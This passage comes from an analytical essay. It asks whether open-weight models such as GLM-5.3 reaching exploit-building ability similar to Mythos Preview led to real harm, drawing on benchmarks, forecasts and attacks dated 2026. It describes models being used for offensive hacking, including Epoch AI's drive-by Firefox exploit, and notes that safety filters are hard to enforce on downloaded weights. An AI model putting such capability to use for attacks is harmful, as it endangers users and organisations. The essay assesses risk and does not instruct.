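Research papers would have shown little more. Dong and colleagues' audit covers research up to June, but it records which models language researchers use, and its figures would not distinguish Z.AI's work on hacking from ordinary research. Z.AI did describe parts of its method, but only when it released the model, which was too late to be much use as a warning. It had used AI agents to build practice environments, because the training needed more of them than its staff could make, and a separate grading agent to check the tasks.

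A count of strict replications would still be zero, because Anthropic hasn't published Mythos Preview's architecture for anyone to copy. Z.AI reached a similar level at one task without copying the model. Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, in which case GLM-5.3 would have inherited some of their ability. Z.AI didn't respond to Axios about this, and no public count would have recorded such distillation.

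The hardware and construction indicators didn't help either, because the improvement didn't require a new base model. GLM-5.3 was also easier to run than Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model already available, because it has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many.

Capability tests were much more informative, but the most recent one before August was misleading. On July 23, the British and American institutes reported that Kimi K3 failed to produce a full exploit on ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that alarm about open-weight models might be exaggerated. 22 days later, Z.AI announced a model that scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with K3's 32%. The institutes' result was accurate for K3, but a test of one developer's model can't rule out that another developer will release a better one the following month.

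The lag seen in June was a better basis for a forecast. CAISI and AISI had both found GLM-5.2 similar to a February model at hacking, so it was reasonable to expect an open-weight model to match the April models by autumn. Download counts and papers would not have improved that forecast much.

### Did harm follow?

Some of the April warnings were about what attackers would do with the capability, not when they would get it. Lambert quotes Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, who said on April 10 that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, expected attackers to get exploits for almost all software and predicted "chaos". More modestly, Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the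 following months.

Lambert argued on October 6 that the strongest warnings looked wrong, because GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and he saw little sign that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. He thought a release would have led to more incidents and sped up existing trouble, but not created a new kind of danger.

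GLM-5.3 is a fairer test of this than GPT-5.5, although sceptics had also pointed out that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. OpenAI could monitor and block GPT-5.5's users, but critics told Baptista and Chen that Z.AI's filters for risky requests are harder to enforce on downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

Even so, five or six weeks of quiet is weak evidence. If each serious attack that used GLM-5.3 had a 20% chance of becoming public and being linked to the model in that time, there would still be a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of five such attacks had been publicly linked to it. Some of the South Korean bank attacks had already begun when Lambert wrote, and CrowdStrike later found that the attacker had used GLM-5.3 in some sessions.

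The defenders' head start is another problem for Lambert's claim about April. By late August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had found thousands of flaws. Those flaws would still have been open if attackers had received the model on the same day as defenders. We can't tell how much of the calm in September was due to that head start and how much to the warnings being exaggerated. Other tools may also have been able to find many of the bugs, in which case neither side gained as much as Anthropic thought.

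A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed later in October, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and share code. People began calling it "Black October". Reports of hacks increased too, and on October 29 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. The next day, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument. He largely stood by it but was "nervous". He now expected an expensive change in how the industry maintains software, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for it.

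Very little of this can be attributed to open-weight models. A disclosure means that someone, often a defender who wants the flaw fixed, has found and reported it. It needn't show whether they used a model, or which one. Disclosures had already surged in April and May, when only closed models had Mythos-level ability. Open-weight models probably contributed to the disclosures too, since Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, but those would count as defensive work. Lambert himself considers cryptocurrency thefts a poor indicator because the industry has been losing money to hackers for years.

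The South Korean attacks are much more clearly linked to open-weight models, but GLM-5.3 played only a secondary role, so they don't show that Mythos-level ability was necessary. Saxe had argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would benefit most from a private model that could help with every stage of an attack, because no single task was holding most of them back. If he is right, the date when an open-weight model first matched Mythos Preview at building exploits matters less for ordinary crime than for attacks on well-defended software.

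Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 against such software. Its staff used the model to look for flaws and combine them into an attack, and produced a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, without the visitor clicking on anything. Lambert, who quotes the result, points out that a criminal would still have to put the site online and get people to visit it. That is a real obstacle to harming millions of people, but a much smaller one for a spy who needs only one employee to open a link.
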